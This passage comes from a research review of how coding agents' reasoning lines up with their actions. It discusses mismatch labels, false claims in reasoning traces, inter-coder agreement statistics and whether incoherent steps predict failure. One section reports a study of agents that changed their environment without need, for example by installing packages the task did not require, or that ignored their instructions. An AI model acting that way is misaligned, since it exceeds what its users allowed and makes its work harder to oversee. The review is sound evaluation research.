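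For the other labels, the pattern is weaker than Bouzenia and Pradel suggest. They write that misinterpretations occur more often in failing runs, but in their table this is true only for OpenHands, and only by half a percentage point. RepairAgent misread results slightly more often when it succeeded. The differences also don't always go in the direction one would expect from the label names. Refining the previous action, which sounds like good practice, made up a larger share of the action pairs in failed runs than in successful ones for all three agents (21.3% compared with 11.8% for RepairAgent).

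RepairAgent's run on a bug called Cli_11 contains an example of misinterpretation. The agent had submitted a fix and got back a result showing that the fix was empty. At step 6 it apparently took "empty" to refer to something in the program. It analysed the program and planned to change empty function arguments instead of submitting a fix that contained code.

Almost all contradictions between thoughts occurred in RepairAgent, where they were equally common in successful and failed runs. Bouzenia and Pradel point out that RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, which often makes trivial mistakes. Redundant thoughts were also most common in RepairAgent, and their share was nearly twice as high in its failed runs as in its successful ones. It often repeated generic statements such as "The previous fix failed, I need to suggest a new one" without explaining why the fix had failed.

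### The empty fix in Compress_13

The study's fullest example of a mismatch is RepairAgent's run on Compress_13, another bug from Defects4J. By step 5, the agent had found a plausible fix, and it wrote that the fix was successful and all tests had passed. It then tried to refine the fix but submitted an empty one. At step 6, it wrote that the previous fixes had not worked and the bug was still present. The correct patch was already available, but the run continued until step 38, two steps before the limit.

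A coder would record a mismatch in step 5 and a contradiction between the thoughts in steps 5 and 6. The contradiction may have arisen because the tests failed after the empty fix. The agent would then have been right that its latest attempt had not worked, but wrong to conclude that the earlier one had failed too. A coder who read the two thoughts without the action between them would think the agent was more confused than it was.

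Bouzenia and Pradel say the empty fix caused the confusion and the extra steps. Their reading is reasonable, but the transcript can't show what would have happened if the agent had submitted a real refinement. GPT-3.5 might have broken the working fix anyway.

Newer models also lose good fixes. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 runs with seven models from the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families. They examined 914 failed runs in which SWE-agent had edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. In 97 of these runs, an earlier edit had substantially overlapped with the reference solution before the agent overwrote or damaged it. In five, the agent had at one point produced exactly the reference patch. Kim and colleagues submitted these five earlier versions, and all passed the tests.

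Kim and colleagues compared the agents' edits with the reference patch and did not label thoughts, so despite their paper's title, they did not study coherence between thoughts and actions. Their agents may have stated a plan to replace the code and then carried it out, in which case every action would match its thought. RepairAgent's empty fix was a different mistake, because the agent had meant to improve the patch.

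### Why divergence can be a good sign

Two of the three agents had a larger share of divergent actions, which change direction, in their successful runs than in their failed ones. Bouzenia and Pradel explain this by the phases of a repair. An agent that has found the faulty line should stop searching and write a fix, and a coder will usually label that change as divergence. In one OpenHands run on a bug in the web framework Django, the agent spent six steps repeatedly reading about a component called `FilePathField`, then changed course at step 7 and tried to reproduce the bug.

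Part of the difference may also come from the length of the runs. RepairAgent's successful runs averaged 22 steps and its failed runs averaged 40. At those lengths, the percentages work out to about 5.5 divergent pairs per successful run and 6.5 per failed run. The failed runs therefore changed direction slightly more often in total, but the changes made up a smaller share of these longer runs. If every repair needs a few changes of phase, a short run will have a high rate of divergence even if the changes don't help it succeed.

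Run length doesn't explain the difference in repetition in the same way. The same calculation gives about one repeated action in a successful RepairAgent run and more than four in a failed one. A repetition is also a wasted step by definition, because coders use the label only when the second action has no new effect on the agent or the code. Divergence isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent would get that label for leaving either a promising approach or a hopeless one.

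The sequences of actions are consistent with these findings. Bouzenia and Pradel sorted actions into the eight categories described earlier and counted the most common sequences of four. RepairAgent's successful runs often alternated between writing fixes and looking at or explaining the code. In its failed runs, a common sequence was four fixes in a row. RepairAgent must test every fix, so these were probably repeated attempts that had failed the tests. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover sometimes wrote several fixes without testing any of them.

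Repetition is also one of the easier problems for a program to detect. Bouzenia and Pradel suggest looking for recurring sequences during the run and pushing the agent to try something else. Designing such a program would take some care, because repeating a command can be sensible after a temporary failure, and some of the repeated searches in the study followed searches that had found nothing.

### A matching action can follow a false thought

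"Alignment" means only that an action fits the thought before it. In step 2 of the invented repair run, for example, the agent planned a faulty edit and made exactly that edit, so the step counts as aligned. An alignment rate of 98% or 99% is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was good.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, checked whether agents' beliefs about their tasks were true. They collected 400 runs from four open-weight reasoning models, two of them released in August and September 2026, and used a language model to extract 76,537 factual claims from the reasoning traces, including claims about how the existing code behaves and what the task requires. An agent then compared each claim with the original code and documentation. After allowing for errors found in a manual check, Wang and colleagues estimate that at least 9.6% of the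 claims were false.

In one run, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a program reject invalid settings for Redis, a database. It wrote a function to check the settings and reasoned that the program would call the function automatically when it loaded them. The program only called such functions for top-level sections of its configuration, so it never called this one and kept accepting invalid settings. The agent's code matched its thought, so a coder following the five links would have labelled the pair as aligned.

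False claims are too common to be a simple warning sign of failure. They appeared in 205 of the 212 successful runs, often without harm because the final patch did not depend on them or the agent corrected them in time. For example, Qwen3.8 assumed that a software library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected itself when its own check failed. A coder might label the two thoughts as a contradiction, although the agent was right to revise its assumption. Still, Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to at least one false claim.

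The two studies hardly overlap in the material they cover. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out statements of intention, such as a plan to edit a file, because these are neither true nor false. But a coder needs those statements to judge whether an action carries out a thought. An agent could therefore do well on either measure and badly on the other.

### What the five links leave out

Because the scheme covers only neighbouring steps, it can miss most of the consequences of a mistake. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, the agent ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23, when it tried to save its work to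 the repository.

A coder might label the response to the empty output as a misinterpretation, or as a reasonable follow-up, since many commands print nothing when they succeed. Later steps would mostly look coherent, because each one followed sensibly from the last. Coders can use the five links to record the initial misreading, but there is no label for a false assumption that an agent carries through the next 20 steps.

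All 120 runs also involved fixing bugs, where tests or error messages usually give an agent quick and fairly clear feedback. Agents that do research or handle customers' requests may get results that are harder to misread or easier to ignore, but the study provides no evidence on this. Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge this limit and warn that random sampling may have missed rare patterns. They also say that their analysis does not establish causes, though they write elsewhere that a single mismatch can cause failure.

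The three agents are difficult to compare because they used different language models. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents are built, makes this criticism of several studies of agent runs, including this one. RepairAgent's contradictions might come from GPT-3.5, the agent's design or the Java bugs it had to fix. Testing the same model in all three agents would have separated at least the first two explanations.

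The percentages in the table should not be read as estimates for current agents. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and only about 27% of the agents' original runs succeeded. By comparison, two of the open-weight models that Wang and colleagues tested solved more than 60% of their tasks, though on a different benchmark.

### Later studies and newer models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the five links to models released in 2026. Several studies have examined newer agents with other methods, and each addresses some of the same questions.

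Zhao and colleagues come closest in how much people read. A language model drafted labels for 1,794 runs of seven models, mostly from 2025. Two people then reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs, identified the error that decided its outcome, and assigned that error a cause. In 4.4% of failures, the cause was that the agent misread an output, and in 4.1% it was that the agent continued despite evidence against its assumption. These categories resemble "misinterpretation" and "no influence", but the percentages are not comparable with those in the table above, because Zhao and colleagues counted one decisive error per failed run, while Bouzenia and Pradel counted every pair.

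Repetition was still common in these runs. Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents did after the point from which they never recovered. In 15% of failed runs, the agent mainly kept trying the same approach. In another 24%, it recognised that something was wrong but kept trying to fix the wrong problem. Many of those attempts would probably not count as repetition under the five links, because the agent tried a different change each time.

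In the largest of these studies, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used a program to classify the actions in 143,209 runs by 117 models. One of their measures counts failed commands that an agent immediately retries in the same form. This measure is a narrower version of the repetition label and needs no human coder. Badertdinov and Golubev did not inspect reasoning traces, so they can't say whether any of the actions matched a stated intention.

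Bouzenia and Pradel, who studied three agents, suggest that developers could use the mix of actions as a secondary measure of an agent's quality. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that shared the same surrounding software and solved nearly the same proportion of tasks. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures, which included the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code and the number of tests. Different ways of working can apparently lead to similar success rates, which raises doubts about how far one can generalise from three agents. A pattern found in successful runs of RepairAgent may not be a good model for another agent.

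Anyone who repeated the original study today would also have to decide again what counts as a step and a thought. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.4 used an average of 24.4 actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol used 12.8, partly because newer GPT models pack more work into each command. A single action might now contain a search, an edit and a test. If only the test differed from the plan, the coder would need a rule for labelling the whole thought-action pair.

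Thoughts have also become longer. In the runs that Wang and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an average of about 140 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per step, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote about 680. A trace this long may include several plans that the model rejects before it acts. The coder would first have to identify the stated conclusion, which is the model's final decision in the trace, and then compare the action with it. Coding all five links in the 400 runs would also require about 138,000 labels, ten times as many as in the original study.

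Another approach is to make the agent state its intention in a form that a program can check. Bouzenia and Pradel recommend that agents check whether their actions match their thoughts, for example through self-criticism. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a system that requires a coding agent to declare the type of each command and the reason for it. The system rejects incomplete declarations. If the declaration is complete, the system runs the command, compares the files before and after, and records any conflict between the declaration and the changes.

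Such a check would probably have caught the empty fix in Compress_13, since the agent would have declared an edit that changed nothing. It would be less likely to catch the invented repair run. Both tests leave the program's files unchanged, so comparing the files could not show that the agent had run the wrong test.

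## How far human and machine coders agree

Most labels in these studies depend on a reader's judgement, though a program can check some things, such as whether a command changed a file. Two coders might well disagree about the agent that planned a fix and then read documentation. If coders often disagree about such cases, a study's count of mismatches depends on who did the coding. To measure how often they disagree, researchers have two or more coders label the same material separately and then compare the labels. Increasingly, some or all of the coders are language models.

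### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which both coders gave the same label. Its weakness is that coders would agree on some items even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each coder used each label at the same rate but ignored the text. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. If two coders each mark half of 100 pairs as mismatches, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

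Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels among the items. Alpha works with any number of coders, whereas kappa compares two, so studies with three coders usually average kappa over the pairs. Alpha also allows for items that some coders skipped. It can treat some disagreements as worse than others, which helps when coders assign sets of labels that partly overlap.

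Klaus Krippendorff recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.80. These thresholds are conventions, and more disagreement is acceptable in a study that only ranks agents roughly than in one that singles out individual steps.

### When almost every pair is a match

Raw agreement is nearly useless because mismatches are rare. If two coders label 1,000 thought-action pairs and each marks 30 as mismatches, with only 10 in common, they still agree on 96% of the pairs.

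| | Coder B: mismatch | Coder B: match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: mismatch | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Coder A: match | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The coders agree on 960 pairs, or 96%. By chance they would both choose "mismatch" in 0.03 × 0.03 of cases and both choose "match" in 0.97 × 0.97, so P_e is 0.9418. This gives

κ = (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.0182 / 0.0582 ≈ 0.31.

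Alpha is also 0.31. A third coder who marked every pair as a match without looking at the transcripts would agree with coder A on 97% of pairs, more than coder B did, but their kappa with coder A would be exactly 0.

Kappa depends on how common a label is as well as on how careful the coders are. Suppose two coders each catch 80% of the true mismatches and wrongly mark 2% of the matching pairs, with independent errors. Their kappa is about 0.63 if half the pairs are mismatches but about 0.43 if 3% are, even though the coders are equally careful in both cases. A kappa for a rare label is therefore not comparable with one for a common label, and a low kappa doesn't by itself show that the coders were careless.

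For rare labels, a more direct measure of agreement is the share of one coder's mismatches that the other coder also marked. In the table, each coder marked 30 mismatches, but only 10 of these were the same. Both coders would still report an overall rate of 3%, so a study's total can be stable even when its coders disagree about most of the cases it counts.

Coders of real agent logs can also agree on nearly every run and still have a kappa near zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had three people label 200 runs by coding agents and compared their majority verdicts with those of three language models. On whether the agent had changed its environment unnecessarily, for example by installing a package that the task didn't require, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the people on 98% of the runs, but its kappa was −0.01. The paper attributes such low kappas mainly to the rarity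 of the label, which pushes chance agreement close to 100%.

That explanation is correct, but 98% agreement in 200 runs also means only four disagreements. With so few, kappa can be negative only if Claude and the human coders had no violations in common, assuming that violations were rare and both figures come from the same 200 runs. The same is true of Gemini-3-Flash, which had 92.5% agreement and a kappa of −0.01 on this question. Do and colleagues used Gemini's labels for their main results, including a violation rate of 53% for one agent on tasks that involved running or testing code. Many of those violations may be real, but the check against human labels does not support the figure.

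A study of rare mismatches should therefore report all four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate any measure they prefer. It should report these counts separately for the mismatch label, because an average over many labels can hide poor agreement on a rare one. The counts should come from labels the coders assigned before they discussed their disagreements. Both coders also need to see enough mismatches. Bouzenia and Pradel found roughly 65 in 2,822 thought-action pairs, so a second coder who relabelled a random tenth of the pairs would have seen only six or seven. The second coder would do better to label all the pairs, or a random sample plus every pair the first coder marked as a mismatch. The second option saves work, but the researchers would have to correct for the extra mismatches when calculating agreement.

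Bouzenia and Pradel report no coefficient for their agreement checks. Their low overall rate of mismatch may well be about right, since two coders can disagree on many cases and still report similar totals. Their comparison between successful and failed runs is less reliable, because the successful runs contained so few mismatches that a second coder could change the result by reclassifying two or three pairs.

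### Agreement on MAST

In Cemri and colleagues' study, three experts tested the draft of MAST on five runs at a time, and their kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. By then they had rewritten the definitions together, and the runs came from the same collection the definitions were based on, so 0.88 probably overstates how well newcomers would agree.

Kappa fell slightly, to 0.79, on the two systems that had not been used to develop MAST, which suggests that the definitions carry over to other agents. The evidence is still thin, because each expert made only 70 yes-or-no decisions per round (five runs times 14 types of failure), and the human-labelled collection that Cemri and colleagues released contains 21 runs. The coefficients are also averages over all the types, so they don't show whether the experts agreed on reasoning-action mismatch.

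Cemri and colleagues also tested o1, the OpenAI model that applied MAST to the full collection. They compared its labels with the experts' on runs they had set aside, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Machine coder | Raw agreement | Human labels it found | Its labels that humans shared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 without examples | 89% | 62% | 68% | 0.58 |
| o1 with examples | 94% | 77% | 83% | 0.77 |

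Raw agreement rose by only five points, because most of the 14 types are absent from most runs and both versions of the coder got those cases right. The other columns show a much larger improvement. Without examples, o1 missed 38% of the failures that the experts had labelled. Even after three rounds of refinement by the experts, the written definitions alone evidently didn't convey how the experts applied them.

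Even with examples, the machine coder missed nearly a quarter of the human labels, and about one in six of its own labels matched no human label. These errors partly cancel out in a total count of failures, since the model assigned about 92% as many labels as the experts did. They don't cancel out for a developer who wants to know which failures occurred in a particular run.

### Which parts of the work need a person

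Parikh's *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) is the fullest test of how to divide coding between people and machines, though it covers chat replies rather than agent runs. Parikh sent 60 models the same scripted conversations, in which a user insists, for instance, that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows angrier with each turn. The codebook records whether the model held its position or gave in, and has 17 further codes for the model's manner, such as warning the user or naming the user's feelings. The coders never saw a reasoning trace, so none of the codes covers whether a model's reasoning matched its actions.

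Parikh began the codebook with open coding, reading 40 transcripts, writing 97 codes and grouping them into a draft. Six language models from three companies then applied the draft to every transcript. Their disagreements helped Parikh find ambiguous definitions, and Parikh revised the codebook once before freezing it. Parikh rejected a further revision because it made the models agree more with one another but brought them no closer to any human coder's first labels.

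Parikh and two students then used the frozen codebook to label the manner of 50 transcripts that had not supplied any of its examples. Alpha was 0.46 among the three people and 0.66 among the six machines on the same transcripts. The students had only 45 minutes of training on one worked example, so more practice might have narrowed the gap. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether the model had given in. On a separate set of 198 transcripts, each machine's kappa with Parikh's labels was between 0.84 and 0.91. When the same machines used rules written before the codebook, kappa was 0.68 to 0.81, so the codebook accounts for part of the agreement.

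The averages hide large differences between codes. One person applied the code for a model citing its own rules or nature to two of the 50 transcripts, another to six, and the third to none. The machine majority applied another code, for giving in while warning the user, to only two transcripts. On that code, the machine majority's kappas with the three people were 0.48, −0.04 and 0.00, but Parikh considers the label too rare in this sample to estimate agreement. A code for mismatch between reasoning and action in agent runs could easily be too rare as well.

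Parikh next ruled on each case where people and machines had disagreed. This raised alpha among the people to 0.79, and Parikh's corrected labels matched the machine majority at 0.83. The second figure is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges, because at least three machines had already proposed 112 of the 113 labels that the rulings added. However, a student who never saw the machine labels agreed much better with Parikh's corrected labels than with the originals on the two codes that had changed most. For naming the user's feelings, kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.83. Some of the original disagreement apparently arose because Parikh had overlooked things.

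The models were also good at finding categories. One that read the same 40 transcripts, with no description of the study, found 15 of the 17 categories for manner. Another, given a one-sentence description, found all 17. But it proposed 34 categories in all, and several of the extra ones later failed the reliability check, which tests whether two readers apply a category in the same way.

Parikh asked three other models to rank the 17 codes by how well readers would agree on them. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with the agreement observed on the human coders' first labels, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only 17 codes. But the models predicted the human coders' pattern of agreement across codes about as well as the coders predicted each other's, because that pattern differed so much from one coder to another. The result therefore doesn't establish that models are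 worse at the task than people. For now, researchers have to find out which codes are reliable by having people apply them.

Parikh concludes that people should define the codes and their limits and maintain a small set of reference labels, while machines do most of the labelling. This is a sensible starting point for agent transcripts, but the numbers may not hold for them. The chat replies were short and could be coded without specialist knowledge. To decide whether a shell command carries out a stated plan, a coder may need to understand the program, the tools and much of the earlier run.

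### A codebook that machines write and apply

AutoTraceGT, the system that Lu and colleagues built to code agent runs without people, has four parts, which correspond to the stages of grounded theory:

1. An open coder reads one run in chunks of 50 messages. It labels each episode of behaviour and passes a short memo on to the next chunk.
2. An axial coder takes the labels from a batch of runs and groups them into categories. From "orients by scanning" and "maps workspace before acting", for example, it might form the category "initial spatial orientation". It also proposes links between categories, with evidence.
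3. A manager compares the new categories with the existing codebook and adds, merges, splits or flags each one. It logs every decision with a reason.
4. When the codebook has settled, a final coder chooses a central category and writes an account of why runs succeed or fail.

The first three parts repeat until additions to the codebook stay below the 20% threshold. This threshold is lenient, but most runs ended well below it. In 12 runs on SWE-agent transcripts, the median share of additions in the last round was 5.6%. Lowering the threshold to 10% made one model process seven more batches on average. A complete codebook made with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91, while each expert spent more than 20 hours on MAST.

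Lu and colleagues' codebooks covered 75% of the failure types in the human experts' taxonomy for ALFWorld, 74% for GAIA and 91% for WebShop, a simulated online shop. A simpler method, in which a model read as many runs as fitted into one prompt and immediately wrote a codebook, covered between 55% and 64%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the human types listed beside them (75% of 15 types would be 11.25).

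Another language model, GPT-5, decided whether a machine category and a human type described the same failure. Two graduate students checked 100 of these comparisons without seeing the model's answers. Their kappas with GPT-5 were 0.66 and 0.76, and their kappa with each other was 0.74, so GPT-5 agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-5 was also stricter, rejecting seven matches that both students accepted and accepting only one that both rejected. In this sample, using a model as judge did not inflate the coverage figures.

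This check covers only the fairly easy task of comparing two short definitions. It does not show that AutoTraceGT labels individual steps correctly, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often people and machines agree on those labels. This gap matters for "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", the category for announced changes of plan that never happen. A machine found this category without being told to look for mismatches. The students who accepted it as genuine saw the machine's own memos as well as the excerpts, and nobody has measured whether two coders would pick out the same cases. The coders would first need a rule for how long an agent may wait before its announced change counts as unrealised.

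Lu and colleagues also tested whether the categories help to predict failure. A model read the first half of each run and recorded which categories were present and which occurred together, and a statistical classifier predicted the outcome from this record. The score was the chance of ranking a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing would score 50%. With GPT-5 on web-browsing tasks, the classifier scored 81% using the AutoTraceGT categories and 74% using categories that a model had listed from a few example runs. Asking the model directly for a prediction scored 68%.

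The advantage was inconsistent. AutoTraceGT's categories beat both alternatives in five of 12 combinations of model and task, but trailed the simpler list on customer-service tasks with every model. Using both sets of categories together beat both alternatives in ten. The categories evidently contain some information about how a run will end, but a label can predict failure without being accurate. For example, a machine coder might apply "signaled-but-unrealized shifts" to any run in which the agent seems confused, and the label would still help the classifier. The test did not include that category, which came from 50 GAIA runs that had all failed, so it is unknown how often successful agents do the same thing.

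### Coders can agree and be wrong

All these coefficients measure whether coders give the same label, but coders can agree on a wrong label. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Three trained people and five language models applied a 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages that teachers wrote to an AI system. An education expert who had not done any of the coding then compared pairs of label sets without knowing where each came from.

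Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either of them used. This measure suits rare labels because it ignores the labels that both coders left out. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, it would be 10 / 50 = 0.2. Similarity averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and machines. However, when the expert had a preference between a human and a machine label set, they chose the human set 51.5% of the time and the machine set 48.5%, a difference well within chance.

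For some codes, the expert rejected an interpretation that the human coders shared. These coders agreed moderately well on when a message concerned skills in English language arts, but in disputed cases the expert endorsed 61% of the machine labels and 30% of the human ones. The human coders seem to have defined the code too narrowly. For a code about adapting support to students at different levels, the expert instead endorsed 86% of the disputed human labels and 27% of the machine ones.

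One expert made all these judgements, and half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases. As Liu and colleagues point out, a different expert might have sided with the human coders. The study shows that agreement and quality can diverge, but not how often they do. In an older and much smaller experiment, *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that experts often rated human labels that departed from a reference answer higher than machine labels that were closer to it.

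Agreement is still worth measuring, because if coders can't agree on what counts as a mismatch, readers can't tell whose count to believe. High agreement removes that problem but doesn't show that the shared definition is good. MAST's experts, for instance, could reach a high kappa by all adopting the same doubtful rule about messages between agents. To test the definition, a study of agents could borrow the blind comparison and show an experienced programmer two labellings of the same steps without naming their sources.

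Agreement among models is weaker evidence than the same agreement between people with different backgrounds, because models may have similar habits from learning from similar data. The five models in Liu and colleagues' study agreed more with one another (0.37 to 0.68) than with the human coders on average. When all five models applied a label, human coders had applied it in only 63% of cases. Parikh removed each company's coders in turn, and the main differences between companies' models remained. This rules out simple favouritism towards a company's own models, but not habits that all the coders share.

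Results also depend on which model does the coding. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of their decisive comparisons, but preferred Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37%. The difference between models was even larger when Do and colleagues asked whether an agent had read the files it needed. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with the human majority, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.08 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had −0.01 on the same logs. Evidence that some language models can code transcripts is therefore not enough to justify using a particular one, and researchers have to test the model they intend to use on their own codebook and material.

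### Long logs and known outcomes

Agent transcripts are much longer than teachers' messages, and machine coders appear to get worse as the logs grow. Do and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that most disagreements with people came from runs with exceptionally long logs. Their best model reached only 72% raw agreement, with a kappa of 0.37, on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires a coder to keep track of everything the agent did.

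The same model did very well on whether the agent had read certain files, where it could go through a list and look for each file in the log, so length alone doesn't explain the results. This suggests breaking a broad judgement into smaller ones, each with a definite place to look. The link between a thought and the next action is already a small unit, so a machine coder can judge many such links from a short extract. The problem can still affect codes that span a whole run, such as a plan that the agent announces and never carries out. AutoTraceGT's memos carry some information from one chunk to the next, but they may omit a detail that seemed unimportant when the coder wrote them.

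Knowing how a run ended can also influence human and machine coders. Suppose a set of 1,000 pairs from successful runs and a set of 1,000 from failed runs each contain 10 clear mismatches and 20 borderline ones. A coder who counts the borderline ones only when the run failed would report a mismatch rate of 1% for successful runs and 3% for failed runs. This difference would come entirely from the coder, and it would be about as large as the differences that Bouzenia and Pradel found for some agents. They do not mention hiding the outcomes from whoever labelled the pairs. There is no evidence that this bias affected their results, but their design can't rule it out.

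AutoTraceGT normally gives its axial coder the outcomes and prompts it to describe how each behaviour differs between failed and successful runs. This is reasonable for generating ideas about why agents fail, but testing those ideas on the same runs would be unreliable because the coder may have shaped the categories to fit the outcomes. For the prediction experiment, Lu and colleagues state that none of the coding models saw the outcomes, and they built the codebook from runs that they did not use for testing.

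Hiding the final score is easy, but coders can often infer it from the transcript, for example when the last test passes or the agent reaches its step limit. Coders could label each pair before reading further, or work on extracts in random order. Both methods make it harder to apply codes that depend on later events, such as "dropped part" and "postponed part". Coders could apply those in a second pass, after fixing their labels for individual pairs.

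### Reasons that machine coders give

Machine coders usually supply a reason or a quotation with each label, but they are language models too, and the stated reason may not be what produced the label. *Auditing GenAI reasoning in qualitative analysis* (Baidwan, 2026), a small student project, examined how Google's NotebookLM coded eight interviews and found that it retrieved supporting excerpts only after making its coding decisions. The excerpts fitted the codes but did not show how the tool had arrived at them. When passages were ambiguous, the tool gave one interpretation and mentioned others only when asked to reconsider. The project audited one tool with 12 prompts, so it does not show how common the problem is.

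In Parikh's study, an early version of the codebook given to the machines included notes on how reliable each code had been. The machines began to avoid codes whose notes mentioned low agreement, even though low agreement had nothing to do with whether the behaviour was present in a transcript. Parikh removed the notes. Attaching a quotation to each label would not have revealed the problem, because the labels the machines left out would have had no quotations to inspect.

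For many purposes, a machine coder's explanation does not need to show how it actually chose a label. If the coder marks a mismatch and quotes a thought about one test and a command that runs another, a person can verify the mismatch from the transcript, whether or not those lines led the coder to its label, because the label is a claim about the agent's run. Parikh and Lu and colleagues both require a verbatim quotation for every code, which at least makes this check quick.

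Checking quotations can show which mismatches a machine coder reported wrongly, but not which ones it missed. To estimate how many it missed, people also have to read a random sample of the pairs it marked as matches. The sample must be large because mismatches are rare. If the coder had missed 10 mismatches among 970 pairs it marked as matches, a person who checked 100 of those pairs at random would have about a one in three chance of finding none.

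## Whether incoherent steps predict failure

Bouzenia and Pradel describe mismatches as "closely associated with failing trajectories". Their clearest evidence comes from RepairAgent, where 12 of 30 failed runs (40%) contained a mismatch, compared with 1 of 10 successful runs (10%). But this comparison covers only 40 runs, and the failed runs were much longer. The calculations below use the study's figures but are not in the paper.

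### Chance and run length

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap like this if mismatches had nothing to do with the outcome. The ten successful runs would then be a random draw from the 40 runs, 13 of which contain a mismatch. The probability that exactly k of the ten contain one is

P(k) = C(13, k) × C(27, 10 − k) / C(40, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives 7.2% for one run and 1.0% for none. A two-sided test also includes results at the other extreme that are no more likely than the observed one. Here these are six or more runs, with a combined probability of 4.2%. The total is p ≈ 0.12, so chance alone would produce a result at least this unusual about one time in eight. That is weak evidence for a link, but it isn't evidence against one, because the sample is so small. Twice as many runs in the same proportions would have given p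 ≈ 0.01.

Run length can explain much of the gap. If each step independently has probability q of being a mismatch, a run of n steps contains at least one mismatch with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. RepairAgent's overall mismatch rate was 1.4% per step.

| RepairAgent runs | Average steps | Expected share with a mismatch | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 40 | 43% | 40% |
| Successful | 22 | 27% | 10% |

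If every step were equally likely to contain a mismatch, the expected number of failed runs with a mismatch would be almost exactly the number observed. Two or three of the ten successful runs would be expected to have a mismatch. Only one did, but one or none would occur about 21% of the time. The rates per step are no more decisive, at 1.4% in failed runs (about 17 mismatches in 1,200 steps) and 0.8% in successful ones (about two in 220). If 19 mismatches fell on steps at random, two or fewer would be in the successful runs about 42% of the time.

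The evidence for a link is somewhat stronger for the other two agents. In OpenHands, the rate of mismatches per step was more than three times as high in failed runs as in successful ones, a difference that run length alone does not explain. All of AutoCodeRover's mismatches occurred in failed runs, although its failed and successful runs had similar average lengths. But there are few mismatches, and several may come from the same run.

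### Cause, difficulty or exposure

Even a firmly established association between mismatches and failure would have at least three possible explanations. The mismatch may cause the failure, as Bouzenia and Pradel believe happened in Compress_13, where the agent submitted an empty fix. A hard task may cause both, for instance because confusing test results make the agent more likely to slip and less likely to find the bug. Or long runs may give an agent more chances to make a mismatch. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents in simple grid worlds, similarly cautions that its consistency measures do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

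Comparing mismatches per step corrects for the greater number of chances for a mismatch in long runs, but it can also hide the harm a mismatch does. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 steps, so failure makes a run longer. If a mismatch at step 5 leads the agent astray for another 33 steps, the run has one mismatch in 38 steps, which is a low rate even though the mismatch did lasting harm. It would be better to compare mismatches over the same early part of every run, such as the first 15 steps.

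Researchers can control for task difficulty by having the same agent attempt the same task many times and comparing its successful and failed attempts. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a related design for web agents, comparing successful and failed runs of a task to find the decision where they diverge. If mismatches were more common in the failed attempts, task difficulty could not be the reason, but the mismatches might still result from an earlier error, such as a false belief about the code.

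The most direct test of causation is to correct the mismatch and rerun the agent. Researchers would restore the files and transcript to the point just before the mismatch, carry out the action stated in the thought, and let the agent continue. They would also let it continue from the original action. Each version needs many runs, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In Compress_13, this test would show how often RepairAgent finishes the repair when it submits a real refinement instead of an empty one.

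### Larger samples with the task held fixed

Researchers have already had to revise the simpler claim that longer runs predict failure, because the pattern depends on which runs are compared. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were longer than their successful ones, which led to the suggestion that monitoring or early stopping could save computation. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. Every agent took more steps when it failed, with increases of 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer (44.0 steps versus 39.6). Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, which accounts for at least part of the original pattern. The reversal may in turn reflect differences between agents,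 since those that succeed on a task may be stronger ones that habitually take more steps.

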